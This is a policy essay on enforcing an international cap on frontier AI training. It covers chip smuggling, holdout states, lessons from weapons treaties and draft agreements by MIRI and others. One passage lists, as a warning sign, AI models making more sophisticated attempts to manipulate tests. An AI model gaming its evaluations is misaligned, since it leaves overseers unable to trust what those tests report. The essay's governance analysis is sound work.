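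Location checks alone would leave a large gap in an agreement on frontier AI. If a government buys chips legally, keeps them at the declared site and uses them for a forbidden run, every check will come back normal. The parties would also need inspectors, records of use or chips with built-in limits. A chip could, for example, stop working unless its maker renewed a digital license every few months, which would let suppliers cut off chips they had already sold. But many governments would hesitate to buy a chip that a foreign power could switch off, and some would look for another supplier.

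### Whether leaks would be enough for a smaller state

China is unusually well suited to receiving smuggled chips because it has rich technology companies, dozens of dealers, and engineers who can install and repair the hardware without Nvidia's help. A smaller state would have fewer of these, but it would also need far fewer chips. A 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 H100s, which is 4% of Epoch AI's median estimate for China.

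| Chips smuggled | H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ FLOP runs they could do at once, in 100 days each |
|---|---|---|
| To China, low estimate | 290,000 | 10 |
| To China, median | 660,000 | 23 |
| To China, high estimate | 1.6 million | 55 |
| To Russia, one reported case | about 8,000 | none (one run would take a year) |

The best evidence on a buyer other than China comes from Russia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If these were H100s, they could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in under four days. Collecting 29,000 at the same pace and price would take nearly two years and cost about $1.1 billion.

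Plenty of states could afford that. Secrecy would be harder, because large orders attract attention. One broker's order of 2,400 chips, for $120 million, led Nvidia to send staff to check the installation. Yet Epoch AI counts those chips as smuggled, so the inspection apparently didn't prevent the smuggling. A smaller state would have to repeat an order of that size about twelve times, then house the chips at one site or link several, and supply them with about 40 megawatts.

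If chips leaked on the scale of 2024 and 2025, I think almost any state that wanted to break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could do so. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to enforce. A rich and patient government might get around it through smuggling alone, but it would need a year or two, and intelligence agencies would have many chances to notice. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, and there is no sign that anyone outside China has smuggled nearly that many.

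An agreement could also change how many chips are smuggled. Smugglers now draw on the large legal trade with countries such as Malaysia. If the parties sold fewer chips to intermediary states, or only under a shared registry, smugglers would have less to divert. But higher prices outside the agreement would make each smuggled chip more profitable. The parties need to discover a forbidden project before it finishes, which doesn't require catching every shipment. A check that finds a tenth of the missing chips early may therefore be more useful than an indictment that describes all of them a year later.

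### Chips already sold

Supplier controls do little about chips already in place. The roughly 3 million H100-equivalents outside the United States and China would be enough for about a hundred simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP if their owners could combine them.

Suppliers can still threaten to withhold future chips, as the American rule of November 2026 does with data centers that serve Chinese customers. That threat works on a company that plans to buy more chips, but a government that needs only one successful training run may not care about losing access to the next generation of chips.

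Security features in new chips would have the same limitation. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip had the features, chips without them would make up only 16% of the stock after two years, but almost as many of them would exist as before. The parties would also have to control secondhand sales, since a cap on training could leave their own companies with chips to sell. Starting a registry and restricting exports before governments agree on a cap would therefore do more good than waiting for the treaty.

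### China as an alternative supplier

A state that loses access to Nvidia's chips could turn to Huawei. About 3% of Huawei's expected output for 2026, or some 50,000 chips, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 100 days.

China currently has too few chips for its own developers, so it is unlikely to sell large numbers cheaply. A customer would also face the software problems that DeepSeek had with Huawei's chips, and would probably need help from Huawei's engineers. But a government can accept a small commercial loss to help a friendly state. Anwar's refusal to shut out Chinese chip investment suggests that some buyers want to keep the option of Chinese chips open while they depend on the United States.

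The United States and China would therefore have to restrict sales together. If only the United States cut off a non-party, American companies would lose the business and the customer might buy Chinese chips instead. If China joined the ban, the customer would have no other large supplier. China's participation would also greatly reduce smuggling, because the best-documented black market for chips is inside China and its government tolerates it. Chinese customs data already helped reveal the $3.2 billion gap with Malaysia. If both governments compared their records, smuggling would be harder to hide.

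Belfield would prefer to have all the main frontier states in one forum but thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. Such an agency might keep small importers from undercutting allies' regulations for a time. I think it would work much less well as a substitute for wide membership in a cap on training, because China is both the largest buyer of smuggled chips and the only alternative supplier.

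China has no reason to help enforce American chip controls while it is their main target, so cooperation would require controls with a different purpose. The two countries could agree that both may buy or make chips under the same inspections and that neither will supply an uninspected state. The United States has shown with the H200 that it will sell China some chips on conditions. It would be harder to get China to accept lasting dependence on American suppliers, or to get the United States to help China make better chips.

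### Whether controls create new suppliers

Critics argue that export controls give outsiders a reason to build their own chip supply, which eventually destroys the leverage the controls provide. China's experience gives this objection some support. Chinese leaders wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but the controls made the need more urgent and gave the country's chip designers a protected market.

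Resuming sales doesn't seem to reverse China's push to make its own chips. The Institute for Security and Technology finds that the decision to allow H200 sales has not changed that push, although one of the decision's stated aims was to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, China limited imports of the chip. A large state that has lost access once may decide never to depend on the supplier again.

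Belfield replied in 2024 that American controls already created these incentives and that Chinese self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Self-sufficiency in the best chips may still take years, but China already makes enough weaker chips to get around a fixed limit.

The objection is much weaker for other states, because a new chip industry would need machines from the same suppliers that were refusing to sell chips. China could sell them its own chip-making equipment instead, which is another reason to include China in the arrangement. Smaller states are more likely to respond by smuggling chips, buying them from China or making better use of the ones they have.

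A government that can regain access to chips by accepting inspections has less reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on its own factories than one barred from buying chips because of its alliances. But it has to believe the offer will last. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued a worldwide licensing rule and abandoned it, banned sales of the H20 and allowed them again, opened sales of the H200, and then restricted shipments to five more countries. A buyer that has watched this would have good reason to want a second supplier, whatever it thinks of limits on AI. Suppliers could offer more certainty by writing the conditions into a treaty among themselves, which buyers would not have to join.

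## Whether holdouts weaken restraint among the rest

A state that refuses a limit on frontier AI could do harm by example, even if suppliers cut off its chips and it never trains anything dangerous. Other governments might see it refuse and ask why they should keep holding back. This harm depends on other governments noticing the refusal, whereas a safe haven is dangerous because of what developers do there, even if nobody else knows about it.

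The remedies differ too. Withholding chips from a holdout can stop it from serving as a haven for AI development and reassure neighbors who fear its AI, but it won't satisfy a member that thinks it has given up more than its share.

### Three ways a refusal could spread

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that states will not do something even when they could. A holdout could weaken it through fear, resentment or habit.

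Members may waver because they fear that a holdout will overtake them. If so, those that waver are likely to be the holdout's rivals and neighbors, and to cite the holdout as a reason. They are also likely to waver when the holdout becomes more threatening, which may be long after it refused to sign. A weak or friendly holdout would have little effect on members.

A government may also resent a burden that other states escape, even if those states pose no danger to it. We would then expect complaints from states that have no quarrel with the holdout. These complaints would be about how the burden is shared, and they should fade if the members shared it more evenly.

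Finally, governments may stop believing that restraint is normal. This would show mostly in what they say. Violators would stop denying what they did, and other governments would stop condemning them. States far from any holdout would also loosen their own rules. The number of holdouts should affect this belief more than it affects fear.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that companies outside an agreement could undercut those that pay to comply with it, so companies in potential member states would lobby their governments not to join. The team warns that this reluctance to join "could be contagious". It also expects small countries to hesitate because the cost of monitoring outsiders is highest at the start, when few members share it. These are predictions about a treaty that doesn't exist yet, but older weapons treaties provide real cases.

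### Why some states count more than others

The standard account of how norms spread comes from two American political scientists. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and describe three stages:

1. Campaigners persuade a first group of states to adopt the norm.
2. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow quickly, even without pressure at home. They want to look legitimate, to fit in and to be well thought of. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a cascade.
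3. Governments take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

The second stage rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. By 1930, after more than 80 years of campaigning, twenty states had given women the vote, roughly a third of those that then existed. About 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and 122 signed one that December.

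It also matters which states adopt the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain made landmines, so their support in 1997 mattered more than support from a country that had never made or used them. A state can also be critical because others admire it, as many admired South Africa under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree, since the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused to join.

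Finnemore and Sikkink present the one-third figure as a tentative hypothesis and say that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do. Their main examples are norms that succeeded, and they acknowledge that many new norms never reach a tipping point.

A third of the UN's members is about 64 states, three times as many as signed the appeal for mandatory AI tests in September 2026. But the idea of critical states seems more useful than the count, because which states hold out should matter more than how many do. A limit on frontier training can't achieve its purpose if the United States or China ignores it, so both are critical in the strict sense. A state with no chips and no prospect of getting them isn't critical unless other states look to it for moral leadership.

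Limits on AI also lack an advantage that the landmine campaign had. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that norms spread well when they protect innocent people from bodily harm and the link between cause and harm is short. That link is obvious when a child steps on a mine, but the link between a training run and a catastrophe is long, and experts dispute it.

### Nuclear weapons

India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Few other states have followed their example, which suggests that holdouts do not greatly weaken restraint among the rest.

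Few countries have followed the first nuclear powers in building the bomb. In 1963, when four countries had it, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* counts nine today. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA predicted that ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea built them, according to Bunk, an American history website, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons.

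The small number of nuclear-armed states doesn't prove that a norm held the others back. The political scientist Nicholas Miller studied the aftermath of China's first nuclear test in 1964 and found that fear led more states to react than scholars had believed. Of those states, only India built an arsenal, largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop the others.

South Korea shows how a small holdout can affect a neighbor's restraint. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. In January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew. Three months later the United States gave South Korea a larger say in planning for nuclear war, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty. No other state has left the treaty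 since North Korea.

Iran might be the next state to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October 2026 Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described the government as undecided, while the United States was still waging war on Iran. Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) reports growing calls to reconsider membership, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader. It attributes the calls to a loss of confidence in international safeguards after attacks on Iran's nuclear sites. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, so the article is good evidence of the official grievance but not of what the government will do. The attacks came from Israel, which is a holdout, and the United States, which is a party to the treaty.

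Resentment of the treaty has other sources besides holdouts. India has long called it discriminatory because it lets only five members keep nuclear weapons. Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the treaty's review conferences ended in deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026, each time over a single regional issue. Only the 2015 dispute was mainly about a holdout. It concerned a plan for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons, which would have put pressure on Israel. The 2022 dispute was about Russia's conduct in Ukraine, and the 2026 dispute was about Iran. Russia and Iran are both parties to the treaty.

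### Chemical weapons

Iraq used poison gas against Iran in the 1980s and killed as many as 5,000 Kurds with it at Halabja in March 1988, although the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned its use in war. Other governments did little at the time, but the norm against chemical weapons survived. Within five years of Halabja, governments agreed on the much stricter Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every state has since joined.

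Syria's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after killing hundreds of people with sarin, and then carried out more gas attacks. In 2018 Britain accused Russia, also a party, of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and in 2023 they voted Russia off the body that oversees the convention.

Both governments denied the attacks. Finnemore and Sikkink treat excuses as evidence that a norm exists, because nobody makes excuses for behavior that others consider normal. Denials are evidence for the same reason. No party has left the convention over these attacks. The United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons in July 2023, while Syria was still suspected of hiding some.

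But states give up little by forgoing poison gas. It is hard to aim, troops can protect themselves against it, and modern armies have better weapons. A government that believes frontier AI will decide the next war would give up far more by holding back.

### Landmines

According to Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026), five states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine ban, the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The dates come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) and Delval and Rogers's *Legality and Reality* (2025).

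| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland all border Russia, which never joined the Ottawa Convention. In the March 2025 *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, published by the Polish Ministry of National Defence, the ministers wrote that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased". Finland cited its defense needs after Russia's attack on Ukraine as the reason for its withdrawal, according to the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa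 Convention to take effect*.

This is the best evidence for the fear mechanism, though it doesn't show that a refusal to sign is enough to cause that fear. Russia was already outside the treaty when the five states joined, and they stayed in for 13 to 22 years. They began to reconsider only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The ministers also named Belarus, which is a party to the ban, so they were worried about having a hostile neighbor at least as much as about whether that neighbor had signed. Norway, which also borders Russia and helped create the treaty, has stayed in.

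Ukraine did complain that the Mine Ban Treaty bound it but not Russia. In its *Statement of the MFA of Ukraine on the Decision to Withdraw* (2025), the Foreign Ministry calls Ukraine's position "unequal and unjust" and says that Russia's mass use of mines gave Russia an "asymmetric advantage". The ministry thus cites both fear and unfairness. A state at war can't complete a withdrawal from the treaty until the fighting ends. Ukraine therefore declared on July 21, 2025, that it was suspending the treaty, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine’s Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025). The other parties replied that the treaty doesn't allow this.

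There is less sign that governments elsewhere have stopped seeing the ban as normal. No state far from Russia has joined the five in leaving. *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined the ban in the same period, leaving it with 162 members. A yearly monitoring report found that the governments of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had newly used mines, and of these only Ukraine's was bound by the ban.

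The United States is a more worrying case. It never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but for decades it behaved almost as if it had. According to Abramson, it made no new antipersonnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. On December 2, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lifted the limits on where American forces may use them. The timing fits the idea that when states leave a treaty, the weapon it bans seems normal again, but American policy has also changed with almost every president.

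The remaining members reacted mildly. In December 2025 they expressed "regret" about the withdrawals, and New Zealand, speaking also for four Latin American countries, complained that this was too weak. If members of an AI agreement reacted as mildly to the first exit, the next state to consider leaving would have little reason to fear for its reputation.

### Which rivals people name when they reject AI limits

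American officials, companies and commentators have often argued against limits on AI on the grounds that a rival would remain free of them. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) makes this case in full, arguing that global safety agreements will never bind "illiberal nations", and that if the United States accepts new limits, other countries will use the time to catch up or move ahead. The table adds four prominent statements from officials and companies.

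| Date | Who | What they argued against | Rival named |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | McBride and Thierer | Binding AI treaties | China and Russia |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, in advice to the White House | Copyright limits on training data | China |
| May 2025 | Vice President JD Vance, in an interview | Committing to a pause in AI development | China |
| November 2025 | President Trump, in a social media post | Separate AI laws in each American state | China |
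| January 2026 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in an essay | A halt by democracies alone | Authoritarian countries, above all China |

Vance was the least certain of them. He said he didn't know whether the United States could pause, because China might not do the same.

None of the five American statements names a small state. The closest is a line McBride and Thierer quote from the columnist Tyler Cowen, who refers to China, Russia and "many other rival nations". Five statements are a small sample, and no country has yet had the chance to refuse a binding limit that others had accepted. Still, if small outsiders already worried these speakers, one might expect at least one of them to mention the United Arab Emirates or India.

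Some of these arguments may be excuses, since OpenAI had a commercial interest in cheap training data and Trump had other reasons for wanting to override state laws. The lack of binding limits on China also didn't stop the heads of leading developers from calling for a slowdown in September 2026. But because no company wants to slow down alone, having unrestricted rivals may affect companies' actions more than their public statements.

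A government may fear a rival that isn't the most capable one. McBride and Thierer name Russia because it is hostile, though by Mahmood's account it is as much as four years behind the United States and China in AI. A small holdout could therefore matter to its neighbors even if the United States and China ignored it. North Korea, for instance, has hardly any chips, but its AI might still frighten South Korea. If South Korea then refused to restrict its memory makers, the agreement would lose one of its main suppliers.

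Some governments may also limit AI because they fear its effects at home, a reason that would remain even if other states held out. Mahmood reports that China's top spy chief has warned that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

### How waiting for everyone weakens restraint

Insisting that every state take part can also weaken restraint, because each state that stays out gives others an excuse to do the same. Egypt has long refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The nuclear test ban still lacks ratifications it needs to take effect. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and in November 2023 Russia withdrew its own ratification, saying it was only matching the American position.

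The landmine campaigners avoided this problem by going ahead without the holdouts. Earlier UN talks had required every state's consent and produced only modest limits, because the countries that used mines most would not agree to more. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to come back in 14 months and sign a complete ban, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The ban took effect in March 1999, and 94 countries have since finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines. For years even the big countries that hadn't joined largely refrained from using mines.

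Holdouts may even have helped the bans on landmines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives). The political scientist Margarita Petrova, who studied both bans, argues that new norms can spread because great powers oppose them, if campaigners and leading states push hard enough. On this view, an American refusal to join can rally other governments behind a ban.

The landmine ban worked without every state taking part, partly because it does some good wherever a state obeys it. Croatia's fields are safe to walk in whether or not Russia has signed. A limit on AI training gives its members no such local benefit if the harm they fear could come from anywhere. The first members of the landmine ban also included countries that had made and used mines, such as France and Britain. The governments that signed the September 2026 appeal do little frontier training,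 so if they went ahead alone, they would set an example but restrain almost no one now at the frontier.

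## How proposed agreements deal with states that stay outside

Most plans for limiting frontier AI start with the states that already have leading developers, which leaves the question of how to treat the other states. The most detailed plan is the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI. Finke examines how states could leave a similar agreement. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes copying the methods of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose risk group she once chaired.

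| | Scher and colleagues | Finke | Wagman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins first | United States and China | China and the members of NATO | United States and China, with a wider group such as the G20 |
| Pressure and rewards | No AI chips and possible sanctions for outsiders; supervised computing power and aid for members | Pressure from the parties to sign | Market access for those who comply, rising costs for those who don't |
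| If an outsider catches up | The parties disrupt the project | Parties can leave on four months' notice | The costs keep rising |

### Who has to join first

The choice of founding members determines which possible hosts start outside. Finke's coalition of 33 states would include only three of the eleven possible hosts discussed earlier: Canada, France and Britain. It would also leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so it could control the supply of chips only through American and Dutch law. The G20 includes all of the eleven except Malaysia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. (The Secure Chips Agreement that Belfield proposes would start with the chip suppliers instead.)

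All three plans in the table need both the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the legal website Just Security, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right, the two countries could begin without waiting for anyone else. But a third state that could catch up would weaken the case for restraint, because either country could then lose its lead even if the other kept its word.

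Chatham House, a London think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for the United States and China at present. The United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and China can't accept outside access to confidential model parameters and training processes.

The United States and China are also building rival groups. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026) describes an August 2026 Reuters report on a draft American letter to dozens of countries, which said that joining China's AI framework would exclude them from an American-led coalition. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that objects to the policy, but The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition* (2026) covers the same plan. If the two sides treat membership as a test of loyalty, a country like Malaysia will be an outsider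 to one of them whatever it does.

### The rules in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join their proposed agreement, but only a few to have a say in changing it, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. States with significant power or leverage over AI could join the council later.

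The rules for a training run depend on its size. The last column shows how long 16 H100s would take at 40% of peak speed.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 18 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run | 18 days to five years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than five years |

The companion treaty text from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by two MIRI researchers, would bar anyone from keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. One owner with 16 chips would need five years to reach the forbidden level, but 19 such owners could reach it in about 100 days by linking their chips, so the text counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. Each party would have 120 days to find its clusters above the limit and move them to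 declared sites.

The companion text would also limit further training of any model that existed before the treaty to 10²³ FLOP, including training by people who start from a downloaded model.

Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the declared chips, because nobody has yet built reliable ways to check their use from a distance. Parties would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

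The paper acknowledges that its proposal has serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. The paper also considers destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others much longer to intervene. The proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's models.

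The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues would lift it only once researchers had, for example, a years-long record of success in making AI systems do what people intend. Yet they expect the next country to catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China halt. The parties would therefore have to hold outsiders back for much longer than that.

### What outsiders lose and what they can gain

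Under the agreement proposed by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the parties would not supply AI chips or chip-making machines to a state that stayed outside. They could also ban imports of its AI services and restrict the raw materials it needs. If the state moved toward superintelligence anyway, the parties could impose sanctions, then carry out cyber operations against the project, then seize or disable its hardware. In extreme cases, they could destroy the hardware.

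Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help. Rich members would share the cost of monitoring, and the founders would pay for most of it early on, so a small state would have less reason to worry about the expense. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

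The coalition could take the same steps against any state that exceeded the limit, whether or not it had joined. The limit therefore applies to every state, but only those that join get supervised chips, aid and a voice in the rules.

A proposed halt that "must extend to all countries" can begin with only some of them, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team later wrote that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker". But the team also says that a pause without global coverage can't fully eliminate the risk. It aims for at least as much adherence as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has, and four states with nuclear weapons are outside that treaty. If one AI project is enough to cause a catastrophe, a coalition that met this goal would still depend on its power over the last few holdouts.

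ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that no binding agreement on extreme risks will win broad support unless the same deal includes access to AI. It suggests helping countries adapt open models, pooling computing power within regions and treating open models as public goods. Nobody could take an open model back, which would make this offer more attractive than MIRI's but leave the parties with less to withhold from a state that broke the rules. Regional computing centers might suit both sides if governments declared them and admitted inspectors, since several governments would then share control of the chips.

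### If an outsider catches up

Finke assumes that no party can remotely switch off another's chips. Under that assumption, parties keep to the limit mainly to protect their reputations, and they will want a way out if an outsider threatens to overtake them.

His four-month notice period equals the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. A party that gives notice on the day an outsider starts building one is therefore free to train by the time the outsider's site is ready, and the party already has its own chips and buildings.

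With a four-month notice period, if the party notices the site after two months, the outsider will have had two months to train by the time the party is free of the agreement, enough to complete about 60% of a 100-day run. With a 12-month notice period, the outsider would have an eight-month head start even if the party noticed at once. Four months is a short notice period for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

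Finke's calculation also assumes a high limit, at which a run takes about as much compute as one American data center contributes to a current frontier run. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290 H100s for 100 days. An outsider could install those in an existing building within weeks, so a four-month notice period would be far too long. Finke recognizes that smaller sites would take less time to build. He also assumes that the parties can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's purchase of chips. If they could, they would have more warning and could accept a longer notice period.

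MIRI's plan makes leaving much harder. A state that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralize its large clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced toward superintelligence. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes these terms because the parties would hold most of the world's chips, which would make a departing party more dangerous than a typical outsider.

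The two plans fail in different ways. Under Finke's terms, one outside state's new data center, or a mistaken intelligence report, could lead several great powers to resume training. MIRI's terms would require the parties to stay in the treaty and stop the outside state, which might not work. A party that expected this to fail would probably leave, even though the treaty required it to stay.

Raising the limit by agreement would do less damage than a series of withdrawals. Finke recommends that the parties set up an organization at the start. After a fixed period, it would specify when development could safely resume. He would let individual parties withdraw only in extraordinary events.

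International law lets states leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks the chance that a state outside the treaty will overtake the parties could qualify. But the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee. Anyone negotiating an AI agreement now would foresee that possibility, so an explicit right to withdraw in that case would be safer.

### Lists and warning signs

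Under Wagman's FATF-style system, panels of experts from governments and companies would judge whether states and developers met shared standards. An outsider that met them could gain access to markets without waiting to join a treaty. A state that had begun to register its chips but couldn't yet inspect them could hold an intermediate status, like that of countries on the FATF's gray list.

Wagman calls an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient, because only a broader coalition can keep up the pressure on everyone else. In September, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposed that the two rivals start by agreeing in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests. Certain kinds of development would slow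 or stop if the signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up.

Such a brake might be easier to accept than a decades-long halt, and states outside it would face stronger leaders in AI when it came into force. But most of the signs on Wagman's list appear inside a laboratory, and evaluators in American and Chinese companies could not see a project in a state that let no evaluators in. The only sign on the list that other governments could easily look for from outside is an unusual increase in chip use.

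### Starting small and adding members

A treaty that many states can accept may require little of them. In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states can reduce this problem by admitting members in stages. The states that want the most cooperation write the rules, and others join once they are willing to accept them.

Suppose seven governments want limits of different strictness, scored 10 (the strictest), 9, 8, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If all seven negotiate at once and the majority decides, they settle on 4, the middle score. If the three that want the strictest limits start alone, they choose 9 by the same rule. The other four may still join later if the chips, aid or trade they gain are worth accepting the stricter limit for.

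Once all seven states belong, the four latecomers have a majority and could vote to loosen the limit. If loosening it takes two-thirds of the votes, they need five, one more than they have. How strict the treaty stays therefore depends on its voting rules as well as on who joined first.

MIRI's two texts propose different councils. One starts with the United States and China, and would protect strict rules as long as both still wanted them. The other, in the companion treaty, has 15 seats: five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Eight votes could approve a higher training limit if the agency's staff proposed one. That gives more governments a say, but it also lets states that joined reluctantly weaken the limit.

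The states most committed to limiting AI have few of the chips needed for training, which is the main difficulty with starting an agreement among them. An agreement on training therefore has to start with the most capable states, even if they want weaker rules.

The political scientist Michael Gilligan raised another objection in 2004. He showed that a treaty doesn't have to become weaker as it grows if its members can take on different duties. This fits AI fairly well. A cap on training barely restricts a state with no large clusters, so a hundred such states could join without the cap being loosened. They could promise to report chip imports and prosecute smugglers, while the large powers accepted inspectors. But a looser cap for one capable state would give developers a place inside the treaty to train models that other members prohibit.

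Some plans would start with weaker requirements for every state. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and suggests a treaty with a compute threshold above which development would have to meet further requirements. States that reject a halt might accept such a treaty, and the parties could tighten the rules later. However, agreements that expand in stages usually take a long time to do so. The European Union began with six members in the 1950s and took about half a century to reach 25, and an AI agreement would need to expand much faster.

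### Whether the parties may act against states that never agreed

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds only states that consent to it. A state that has not joined the agreement would therefore not break it by training a model above the limit.

The parties to an agreement could refuse to sell chips to a state that stays outside, as long as they respected their trade commitments, because states are generally free to choose whom they supply. Wrecking a data center through a cyber operation or seizing hardware on another state's territory is ordinarily illegal. A state may normally take such measures only in response to a breach of a duty owed to it, and even then it may not use force. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization, and a training run is hard to describe as an armed attack.

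The parties could also argue that a state that allows reckless AI training violates its existing duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to harm other states. No court has applied this duty to AI, and the parties would have to show that the danger was serious. Authorization from the Security Council would be a much firmer legal basis. If the United States and China led the agreement, the only other states that could veto authorization would be Russia, Britain and France.

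The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a practical objection to excluding people from the rules, arguing that those expected to comply must have had some part in shaping them, and that inspectors need to see the places where the risks are. A coalition that excluded Malaysia, for instance, would still need Malaysia's customs records and permission to enter its data centers.

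Defenders of coercion can reply that if a project in one country could kill people everywhere, those people never consented to the risk either. This is a strong argument for stopping a clearly dangerous project, but a weaker one for enforcing a limit that Scher and colleagues set low because nobody knows where the danger begins. Under the companion treaty, any unauthorized development above the limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. Abu Dhabi's Falcon 180B, an ordinary language model by 2023 standards, took nearly four times as much compute as the limit allows. The coalition could therefore treat a similar training run in a non-party state as an attempt to build a system able to destroy humanity.

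### What force could achieve

The MIRI Technical Governance Team gives North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with states that seek dangerous technology, but neither is encouraging. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions, and years of sabotage delayed Iran's program but did not prevent a war. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and people into secret nuclear work.

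An attacker also has less time to stop an AI project. Bombing a factory destroys machines that may take years to replace, but a developer can copy a finished model to another country in under an hour, so an attack has to come before training ends, when it is hardest to know what the model will be able to do. The data center may also run services for banks and hospitals. If its owner has nuclear weapons, or an ally that does, a mistake about it could lead to war.

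The parties could reduce this danger by asking to inspect a suspicious site before taking other action. MIRI's plan provides for inspections at 24 hours' notice in response to credible concerns, and a process for settling disputes among parties. Extending both to non-parties would delay action by a few days at most. A government with nothing to hide could then clear itself without signing the treaty. If a government refused, the parties would have better grounds for going to the Security Council.
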